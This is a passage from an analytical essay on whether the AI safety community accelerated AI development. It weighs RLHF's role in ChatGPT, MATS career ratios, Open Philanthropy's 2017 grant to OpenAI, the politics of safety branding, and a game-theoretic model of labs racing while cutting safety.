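Habryka disagreed with both. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. He pointed to the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said that no other lab focused on making AI systems more capable had set up its own RLHF process except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

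Christiano replied that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in ways other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it for conversation, given it an interface that anyone could use, and built it on a better underlying model. He added that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by GPT-4 at the latest. In direct comparisons of OpenAI's models with and without RLHF, he had seen real but modest gains.

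Early in 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, and participants disagreed about why. Habryka, relying on a guess by Gwern that Microsoft had not used RLHF, said RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly, because the chatbot kept repeating itself and earlier models without RLHF had not. Since nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, the episode is weak evidence for either side.

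Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when they converted investment into time. Habryka very roughly estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted went much more directly towards AGI than most investment in AI, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

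Christiano first objected to crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment because, if every cause of the boom got that much credit, the total would exceed the actual investment. He later withdrew part of this objection. When independent causes combine, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add, rather than the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, it could have 100 separate causes that each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So $10 billion for ChatGPT alone was not obviously absurd.

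These estimates all cover ChatGPT as a whole, including its interface and timing. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks on his figures.

Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which was also close. Its researchers described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Irving, one of the leaders of that work, had moved there from OpenAI. Christiano's main example of someone who would have developed RLHF anyway was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that the work was speeding up commercial AI. Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, which supports Habryka's answer. Most of the people likely to have done the safety community's work on RLHF in its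 members' place were also in or near that community, so each person's work was easier to replace than the group's.

Supervised learning is therefore the more important substitute. Google had trained a capable chatbot without RLHF, and Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public by September 2022. Some company would probably have had a popular chatbot within a year of ChatGPT's release even if nobody had worked on RLHF. Making one that a large company could safely sell to its customers might have taken longer.

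Another commenter thought that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work had no net effect. The reply was that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. That is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Christiano valued the early work because it let safety researchers start sooner on harder problems. If it did gain them years, it also gave companies a useful commercial method sooner. He admitted that most of the follow-up research had not worked very well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only after GPT-3. For him, the most convincing argument that his work had achieved little was that safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

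He also thought that side effects would have cancelled most of the benefit of slowing progress. For example, if researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out what it could do.

Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT is 16 weeks, well short of the six months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range. If Greenblatt is right, most of the speed-up must have come from elsewhere, and the work on scale is the obvious candidate. Christiano seemed to agree, saying that the big argument that safety-minded people had done harm rested on their part in training language models rather than on RLHF.

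### Recruitment and the MATS ratios

The staff who built GPT-3 came to OpenAI mostly through friends, colleagues and their own interest in AI. Since then the safety community has built a more organised route into the field. 80,000 Hours gives individual career advice and runs a job board. University groups introduce students to the risks of AI, and training programmes match promising researchers with mentors, some of whom work at the labs.

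In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 25% put a university group among their top four influences, 20% put 80,000 Hours and 11% put Yudkowsky's writing. These shares may be too high, because Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and respondents knew that it funded many of those organisations. The survey also mostly left out people who were building more powerful AI, so it can't show how many people the same routes led into that work.

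One of Bergal's examples is Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind. As a student at Cambridge, he expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it, and put him in touch with people who worked on it at the labs. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but took three AI safety internships instead and then joined Anthropic. Without that advice, he might have become a trader rather than an AI safety researcher. Similarly, a recruit who went on to speed up a lab might not have entered the field without such advice.

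MATS, which began in late 2021 and pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones to work on alignment, has the best figures of any programme. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023), who co-leads MATS, answered the charge that it was training people who would speed up AI. He wrote that the typical participant was already a graduate student in computing, mathematics or physics, and that most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants hard questions about safety, which should have put off people who only wanted a career in AI. He thought that adding one typical participant to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered for the risk, such as image generation.

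The same worry came up in March 2026 in the comments on Bergal's post. One commenter illustrated it with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, but the number of capabilities researchers rises by 5%. The better ratio does little to help if what matters is how fast AI arrives.

The real figures are far more favourable than that. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% of former participants had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. That is about 35 people with jobs or internships in safety for each one in capabilities. The 1.4% may be a single person. In a correction, *MATS alumni impact analysis* removed people from outside the report's period from its list of alumni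 in capabilities work, and two of the three who remained had answered too late to be included in the statistics.

A commenter who called MATS alumni "our alumni" gave a less favourable ratio of 8 in safety roles to 1 in capabilities, based on data tracking their careers over time. The ratio may be lower because people drift towards capabilities work after they leave the programme, or because the two counts used different definitions. The commenter thought one new safety researcher would offset about 100 new capabilities researchers of typical ability, though 10 would not be a crazy figure either. At 100 to 1, MATS would break even if 800 people went into capabilities work for every 8 in safety.

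It is doubtful that a typical researcher is the right unit for such ratios. If a few people at OpenAI brought GPT-3 forward by months, one person among the alumni who became as influential as Amodei could matter more than hundreds of typical capabilities researchers. Labs also try to hire people who are better than the typical researcher. A pretraining team, which gives a model its basic abilities, directly affects how capable the next model is, and Anthropic's pretraining team is one of the employers on the list.

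The line between safety and capabilities is also less clear than it looks from the figures. The people who developed RLHF would have counted as safety researchers by job title, but companies later used RLHF to sell chatbots. One participant in the 2026 discussion worried that much of today's alignment research would likewise make current systems more useful without solving the problems of much more powerful ones. The ratios also leave out what people would have done without MATS. If Kidd is right that most would have worked in AI anyway, MATS may have moved some of them out of capabilities work, which is better than only adding a safety researcher. That extra benefit wouldn't apply to someone like Nanda, who might have become a trader.

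### Where researchers go when they leave

How much one researcher's refusal slows the field also depends on where they go instead. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. In 2022, the 10% of companies that attracted the most AI workers received 73.0% of the moves, up from 55.8% in 2010. Moves by other workers were still more concentrated, with the top 10% of companies receiving about 83%.

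The leading companies also changed more often in AI than in other work. In the United States, 72.6% of the best-connected companies in AI in one year were still in that group the next, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work. So a company outside this group had a real chance of attracting staff from those in it. But Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, and the ten best-connected American employers in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors. Their results describe AI workers in general and may not hold for the few people who design the most advanced models.

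Pay offers are a better guide to that small group. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta would not have needed to offer anything like that if many other people were nearly as good. But a bonus reflects a researcher's value to one company, which includes the harm to the rival that loses them, even though the move leaves the number of researchers in the field unchanged.

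Today a safety-minded engineer who turns down one lab and joins another may slow the first lab slightly, but probably does little to slow the field. Staying out of capabilities work would do more, though for most people still not much. One commenter on Bergal's post expected new recruits to speed up AI much less than earlier ones had, because so many people and so much money now come into AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2017, a researcher who believed in AGI and wanted to build it had few places to work, and each had few such researchers.

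## Endorsement: what association with the safety community gave the labs

A researcher in 2017 who wanted to build AGI but also feared it had to decide whether OpenAI was a respectable place to do so. A grant from a foundation that was trying to prevent an AI catastrophe was better evidence that it was than OpenAI's own assurances or money from a venture capitalist. Any lab can call itself careful, and a venture capitalist's money would have shown only that someone expected a profit.

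A small calculation shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a safety-minded funder backs 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones. Once the applicant learns that this funder has backed the lab, the chance that the lab is careful becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An investment from a venture capitalist who backs careful and careless labs at the same rate leaves the estimate at 50%, whatever its size. Other investors could replace the funder's money, but only a backer with a similar reputation could replace the extra 30 points of confidence.

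By the same calculation, an applicant learns nothing about a lab's care from an endorsement if the funder would partner with any leading lab, careful or careless, in the hope of influencing it. Open Philanthropy gave that hope as one reason for its 2017 grant to OpenAI. It wanted influence over a lab that was likely to matter, even if that lab was not yet a positive force. But it also wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", in a write-up that OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. Readers could reasonably take that as an endorsement of the leaders' character.

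### Hoffman's argument from the price

Hoffman argued that OpenAI probably gave Open Philanthropy a board seat in return for its public support of OpenAI as a safety project. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of what OpenAI's donors had pledged, and he reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat. Some people took the same figure to mean that Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

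A commenter who was friends with someone closely connected to both organisations suggested more innocent explanations. Perhaps OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and would have given him a board seat without a grant, but wanted an excuse to refuse seats to others. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true and saw no conflict with his own account. Or perhaps Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other group could absorb it. Hoffman replied that this would contradict the write-up, which justified the grant by the partnership. He said that most of the alternatives people had offered him implied that somebody had misled the public about the deal.

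The commenter also asked whether OpenAI needed anyone to legitimise it, since it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman said he worried more about people who would arrive a year later than about those who already knew the field. Newcomers would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety work and take this as an endorsement. Many effective altruists gave wherever Open Philanthropy did, and Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups. If it never spoke out about OpenAI's problems, newcomers would assume everyone agreed.

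Another participant offered some evidence that outsiders saw the grants as a ranking. This person remembered commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, calling the OpenAI grant a slap in the face to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received a sixtieth as much. The participant could not link to the comments, which seemed to have been flagged or deleted. Hoffman predicted in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would make it harder for groups like the institute to raise money. The prediction was wrong about the institute's largest potential funder. Seven months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million over three years, more than seven times its 2016 grant.

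Hoffman's argument depends on the grant being small, but he was comparing it with pledges that mostly never arrived. It turned out to be about 23% of the donations OpenAI received through 2021, a meaningful share for almost any organisation, so its size gives little reason to suspect that OpenAI was getting something else in return. Another commenter had suggested in 2017 that the grant might be large enough to matter, and Hoffman answered that such a grant would enlarge a dangerous lab. That may be so, but the harm would then come from the money, not the endorsement.

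Moskovitz's later account suggests a different objection. If young organisations routinely give board seats to major backers, and Altman would not have minded a refusal, then OpenAI gave up little by offering the seat and had no reason to demand much for it. But the comparison with start-ups understates the seat's value. Start-up founders often hold enough shares to outvote an investor, whereas a nonprofit has no shareholders and its board has the final say. OpenAI's board used that power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. Even if OpenAI did not need the deal, it could still have welcomed the good reputation that came with it.

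Open Philanthropy expected the lab's reputation to help safety research. It hoped that close involvement with a leading lab would bring "increased legitimacy for safety-focused work" and better careers for researchers who wanted to do that work. This was a reasonable hope in 2017, when many machine learning researchers respected Sutskever and his colleagues but thought the fear of extinction was eccentric. OpenAI could also benefit from Open Philanthropy's standing with people who feared AGI, so the fact that safety research became more respectable does not show that OpenAI gained nothing.

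### From a good name to recruits and credibility

An endorsement speeds up a lab only if it brings in staff, makes officials and reporters more trusting, or persuades possible opponents to keep quiet. There is evidence for all three effects, but it is strongest for recruitment.

Safety-minded people joined OpenAI, but Greenblatt did not think the 2017 grant drew most of them. Amodei and Christiano had arrived before it, and a friend's decision to work at a lab is probably more persuasive than a foundation's web page. Open Philanthropy's endorsement was therefore partly redundant, because other members of the safety community had already endorsed OpenAI by joining it. If all of them had stayed away and said why, OpenAI would have had nobody to vouch for it to later recruits.

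This kind of recruitment has continued. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after nearly seven years at the foundation he was joining the lab to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. The essay also discusses whether people focused on AI safety should work at such companies. Carlsmith had studied the risks for years and had little need of a funder's opinion of Anthropic, but less experienced people may take his decision as a guide. In a 2025 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company plainly benefits when effective altruism leads someone to work there who otherwise wouldn't have.

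It is harder to show that the community's backing won over officials and the press. Headlines repeated the labs' descriptions of themselves. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the safety community, quoted two in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). One described OpenAI as Musk's new company to stop AI from destroying the world, and the other presented Anthropic's $580 million as money for AI safety and research. But reporters could have got the first description from Musk, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant, and the second from Anthropic's announcement.

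Officials also responded well to lab leaders who talked about danger. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman probably owed this reception to ChatGPT and his willingness to ask for regulation, more than to OpenAI's ties to the safety community, since few senators would have known who had sat on its board in 2017.

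OpenAI still seems to want to be associated with the safety community. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety oversight committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and linked his appointment to the governance structure that followed reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Christiano is not a complete outsider, since he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, but he has a reputation for caution that OpenAI could not give itself.

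### Did Altman head off a stigma?

Some users of the rationalist forums think OpenAI sought the community's approval as a defence. One commenter argued that effective altruists might have made building AGI as shameful as working for a tobacco or oil company, and that Altman saw this threat and averted it by taking Open Philanthropy's money and hiring prominent safety researchers. In this account, most of the community came to disapprove of OpenAI privately but said little in public, and some went to work there. Once ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Altman no longer needed these allies and began to remove them. The commenter admitted to being far from the events, but would have bet at even odds that Altman was watching effective altruism as a threat.

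Altman knew that pursuing AGI could damage a reputation. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports him recalling that in 2014 it was "cancelable" and that people were afraid to talk to him. But he was describing how unusual the goal was then, while the commenter's theory concerns a moral stigma, which had not yet formed. Researchers who feared looking like cranks would not have felt much safer because of a grant from people who worried about extinction, since many of them thought that worry was cranky too.

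The history of the grant doesn't fit a careful plan very well either. Open Philanthropy, not OpenAI, proposed the larger partnership. Altman was OpenAI's co-chair at the time and became its chief executive only in 2019. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The commenter agreed that his concern was probably real. That concern doesn't refute the theory, since a founder can share his critics' fears and still want them on his side, but it is a simpler reason for him to have hired safety researchers.

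The commenter offered no email or testimony that showed Altman's motive. Another participant had an even more cynical theory, that Altman expected Musk to run OpenAI and filled the board with idealists who might one day depose him. The same events fit both theories, so they are weak evidence for either.

A weaker version of the claim does not depend on Altman having planned this. Open Philanthropy could not easily denounce OpenAI while its own executive director sat on OpenAI's board and owed OpenAI loyalty and confidentiality. People with friends at OpenAI also had personal reasons to be polite. Hoffman had predicted that newcomers would mistake such silence for agreement, and this could happen even if everyone involved was sincere.

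### The opposition that the community gave up

Those who think this silence did harm have to show that speaking out would have achieved something. In a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Agrippa argued that lobbying against OpenAI would not have been very hard, because most people already distrust technology giants that use AI to gain power. Agrippa complained that Open Philanthropy and other leaders had instead allied with OpenAI and hoped for the best. Agrippa also thought the community rarely discussed regulation as a way to slow progress partly because these leaders and 80,000 Hours were openly cooperating with OpenAI.

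Another participant replied that it was too late by 2017 because OpenAI's founding had already ended a fragile spirit of cooperation among the people trying to build AGI. In this view, that spirit would not have returned even if the company and all its employees had disappeared, so Open Philanthropy could have done little to change the situation in 2022, apart from slowing AI "by a bit".

This exception weakens the reply considerably, because the dispute about the grant is largely about small delays. The reply also addresses opposition to one lab, whereas Agrippa wanted regulation that would slow them all. But Agrippa was too optimistic about the prospects for regulation in 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no product for sale, and a campaign against it would have had to interest legislators in a danger that most AI researchers dismissed. The community might have done better to start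 building support for later rules, though this would have ended some friendships and might not have produced results for years.

Hostility could also have backfired. One participant in Agrippa's thread pointed out that far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so if the smaller group tried to ostracise the larger one, it might mostly turn people away from alignment research.

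### Activists and oil companies

In the best-known description of this friendliness, an August 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety, they would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two largest companies working to make AI more capable.

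After making the comparison, which people often quote against the labs, Alexander defended the alliance. He acknowledged that hostile campaigns can work, citing Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. But he thought a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt the ones most capable of shame: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

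He called the argument for turning against the labs "pretty slim" and also listed what the community would lose by it. The labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but opposition might make them see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Labs on good terms with the community might also agree to stopgap measures, and one team was already trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

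The case for the campaign looks stronger if one takes Alexander's dates seriously. Four extra years would be a huge gain for anyone who wants time to prepare, and nobody has claimed that the grant brought AGI forward by nearly that much. Alexander said that he had made up the dates and that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, in which case the later date might be much safer even with a careless company in the lead. His conclusion therefore depends on how far behind the less careful companies are and how much worse they would be. He judged the campaign mainly by its effect on friendly companies, but a law that applied to every company would not give the lead to the least careful one. He considered such laws separately and saw China as the main obstacle.

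AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply that takes its title from Alexander's phrase, gave another reason why the two groups got on. Unlike environmentalists and oil companies, people who work on AI safety and people who make AI more capable often share a hope for a technological utopia and expect AI to be the best tool for building it. This weakens the idea that OpenAI secured the community's silence. Many members did not want to stop AGI permanently, so they might never have run a campaign like those against tobacco or coal, even without Open Philanthropy's grant.

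### What a safety reputation is worth now

The political value of this association has changed sharply since 2017. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of having an agenda to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states. According to 404 Media, he was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for a California law that makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols. Fortune (2025) reported that he also accused the company of attempting "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules for its own benefit. Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing how much he agreed with the administration and praising recent comments by Vice President JD Vance.

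A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed how a safety reputation could both hurt and help Anthropic. The company resisted the administration's demands over how the military could use its models, including for domestic surveillance, and the government banned federal contracts with it. According to The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, much of Silicon Valley then rallied behind the company, and the publicity reportedly helped its Claude app overtake ChatGPT in downloads that March. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist, suspected that Anthropic had wanted this, partly so that its employees could still feel welcome in liberal circles. If he is right about the motive, a safety reputation also helps the company keep staff.

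But Anthropic earned that support by refusing a powerful customer, which has little to do with who funded it in 2021. Refusing a customer and losing government contracts as a result is also better evidence of principle than receiving a grant, because a careless company would be less willing to give them up. However, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in 2026, after Anthropic weakened one of its main safety commitments, that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

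By September 2026, effective altruism had become a political target, and a link to it was a liability with the Trump administration. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) described attacks on the movement by senior figures in the administration, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Official Defense Department accounts spread a slogan that set Americanism against effective altruism, according to *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (La Opinión, 2026). In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

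Anthropic's leaders had begun to distance themselves from effective altruism well before then. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told a magazine that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Forum users found this hard to believe from someone married to Karnofsky, and several called it dishonest. In a later interview she compared her position to agreeing with parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party. Her brother also says he is not part of the movement, though The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it.

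Some forum users traced the distancing to the 2022 collapse of FTX, which made Bankman-Fried the movement's most notorious member. Others complained that Anthropic was taking staff and goodwill from a community whose name it would no longer use. OpenAI is also selective about what it advertises. Its announcement of Christiano's appointment describes his research and government work at length but does not mention that he once advised Open Philanthropy.

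## Competition: whether an additional lab makes the others go faster

A new lab can speed up AI even if it brings no new money or staff into the field. Suppose its investors and researchers would otherwise have gone to an existing lab. Replacement is then complete across the field, but the existing labs have one more rival that might beat them to a product or to AGI, so they may release sooner or test less. In the earlier formula, k is the part of this reaction that speeds up AI, and people who disagree about Anthropic often disagree mainly about the size of k.

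### A model of the race

The safety community's best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute technical report published in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

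A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

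Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

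Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain ε × s × e / μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams are completely safe. Otherwise, each extra team lowers s. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it seldom benefits from its own precautions.

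When each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take more risks. When every capability is public, the result depends only on the gap, Δ, between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up gives up once losing is worth at least as much as winning, and the safest choice that lets the leader keep its lead is

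s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1.

This table shows the chance of disaster that the model gives when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, a third team makes a disaster more likely whatever the teams know, but later entrants matter less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the third team adds 33 percentage points of risk, the fourth 17 and the sixth about 7. This gives some support both to people who worry about the second or third lab and to people who say that one more lab hardly matters in a crowded field.

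Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own. If enmity and μ are both low, though, the risk can be lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

More teams means more danger, with one exception. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weak teams skimp on safety, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

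In the public case, a lab can also do harm without winning. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.9 ahead of its only rival. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If a new team starts 0.2 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the new team had started behind the existing runner-up, nothing would have changed. By this reasoning, the harm from OpenAI in 2017 or Anthropic in 2022 depends on whether it was closer to the leader than any other lab was.

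### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't represent time, so it can show labs taking less care but not AGI arriving months earlier. It also assumes that there is a single winner, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that teams have their own reasons to make an AI safe in some respects, since it has to work in the real world. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could enforce a minimum level of safety would limit how far teams could cut it, however many teams there were.

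The most important assumption here is that every team understands the danger. A team that sees no risk of disaster has no reason to take precautions even without rivals, so another competitor can't make it less careful. The model's race to the bottom happens among teams that would have been careful if they had felt less pressure from rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also recommended reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. OpenAI adopted a similar idea in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

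### DeepMind's lead

In 2017 Hoffman made a similar argument about the real labs. He wrote that DeepMind had been the leading research organisation, far enough ahead that it could have stopped to check its work if it thought it was about to do something really dangerous. Now that people saw OpenAI as a credible close competitor, it was harder for DeepMind to stop. He argued that, however dangerous one thought DeepMind was alone, it was more dangerous with a rival. OpenAI also published its results, which would help others catch up, including some who might care less about safety.

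Hoffman argued that two labs could race even if neither was greedy, because each team has more reason to trust itself than its rival. If one team skips some safety steps for fear that the other will release a dangerous AI first, the other may notice and rush out its own system, which it thinks is probably safe. He worried most about a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself faster than people can keep up and nobody gets a second chance.

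His arms-race argument also applied only if the two labs were working on something highly relevant to superintelligence, and he thought it more likely that neither was. In that case, OpenAI's main harm would be to draw attention and money away from groups that were. Nobody would assume that about the two labs now, so the arms-race half of his argument has become the more important one.

DeepMind may not have had a comfortable lead to lose. It was far ahead in games, having beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but researchers elsewhere at Google invented the transformer, and no lab had a large language model yet. DeepMind also didn't rush out a product in response to OpenAI's early language models. After GPT-3, it trained a larger model within months, then waited about a year before describing it in public.

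Google reacted much faster to ChatGPT. It had kept its own chatbot from the public, partly to protect its reputation, but it announced a rival called Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Hoffman was right that a close competitor would make Google hurry, but it took more than five years and a hugely popular product.

### The 2023 argument about Anthropic

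The model can't represent a lab that is more careful than its rivals, because every team in it follows the same rule. Such a lab might reduce the overall risk even if it made the others less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% without the new lab. With the new lab, the chance is 10% if it wins and 30% if another lab wins, because its presence leads the others to skimp on safety. The new lab then has to win half the time to keep the overall risk at 20%. If the others copied its precautions, it could win less often without raising the risk.

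In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (June 2023), Karnofsky made the case for what he called a successful, careful AI lab. It could earn money for alignment research, develop practices that other labs could copy, and give people who worried about alignment some experience and credibility. If it got several months ahead of everyone else, it could use its AI systems to do huge amounts of safety research. He disclosed that his wife had large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

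*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* argues that such a lab need not speed AI up much, because it could avoid releasing anything more advanced than other labs had already released. Karnofsky thought the lab could still make big profits this way. But he called helping labs the trickiest option on his list and the one with the greatest potential for harm. A lab can always argue that it must move fast today so that it can do good later, and he saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust its leaders.

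One commenter objected that the post had left out the race between labs. The commenter argued that a lab that stays at the frontier and releases products puts pressure on the leader, which makes the leader work faster and more likely to release something carelessly. Karnofsky agreed that this happened and asked for a numerical estimate of the effect, which he thought was small when there were many players because the leader would be under plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did.

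The commenter guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led, or would soon lead, to two extra features in its rivals' products and had brought powerful AI 3 to 5 months closer. The commenter attributed most of that speedup to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought had both probably been released earlier because of Anthropic.

The commenter distrusted the argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise. One more strong lab can attract further investors and show that it is possible to compete. The commenter also saw few players near the frontier. Google had not been a serious one for the past seven months, and nobody else was close to OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a GPT-4 that had fewer features. Now it also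 had to respond to Anthropic's latest advance, a version of Claude that could read about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that a product appearing some months earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. The commenter thought it would, if anything, bring transformative AI forward by more, because an early success brings in money, chips and talent sooner, and these speed up everything that follows.

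That seems wrong to Karnofsky, and I think he is right. If ChatGPT had come later, research would have continued in the meantime, and the labs that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The later boosts to investment would almost certainly have come at some point before transformative AI. Moving all of them forward by three months would bring transformative AI forward by about three months, and it is hard to see why the effect would be larger.

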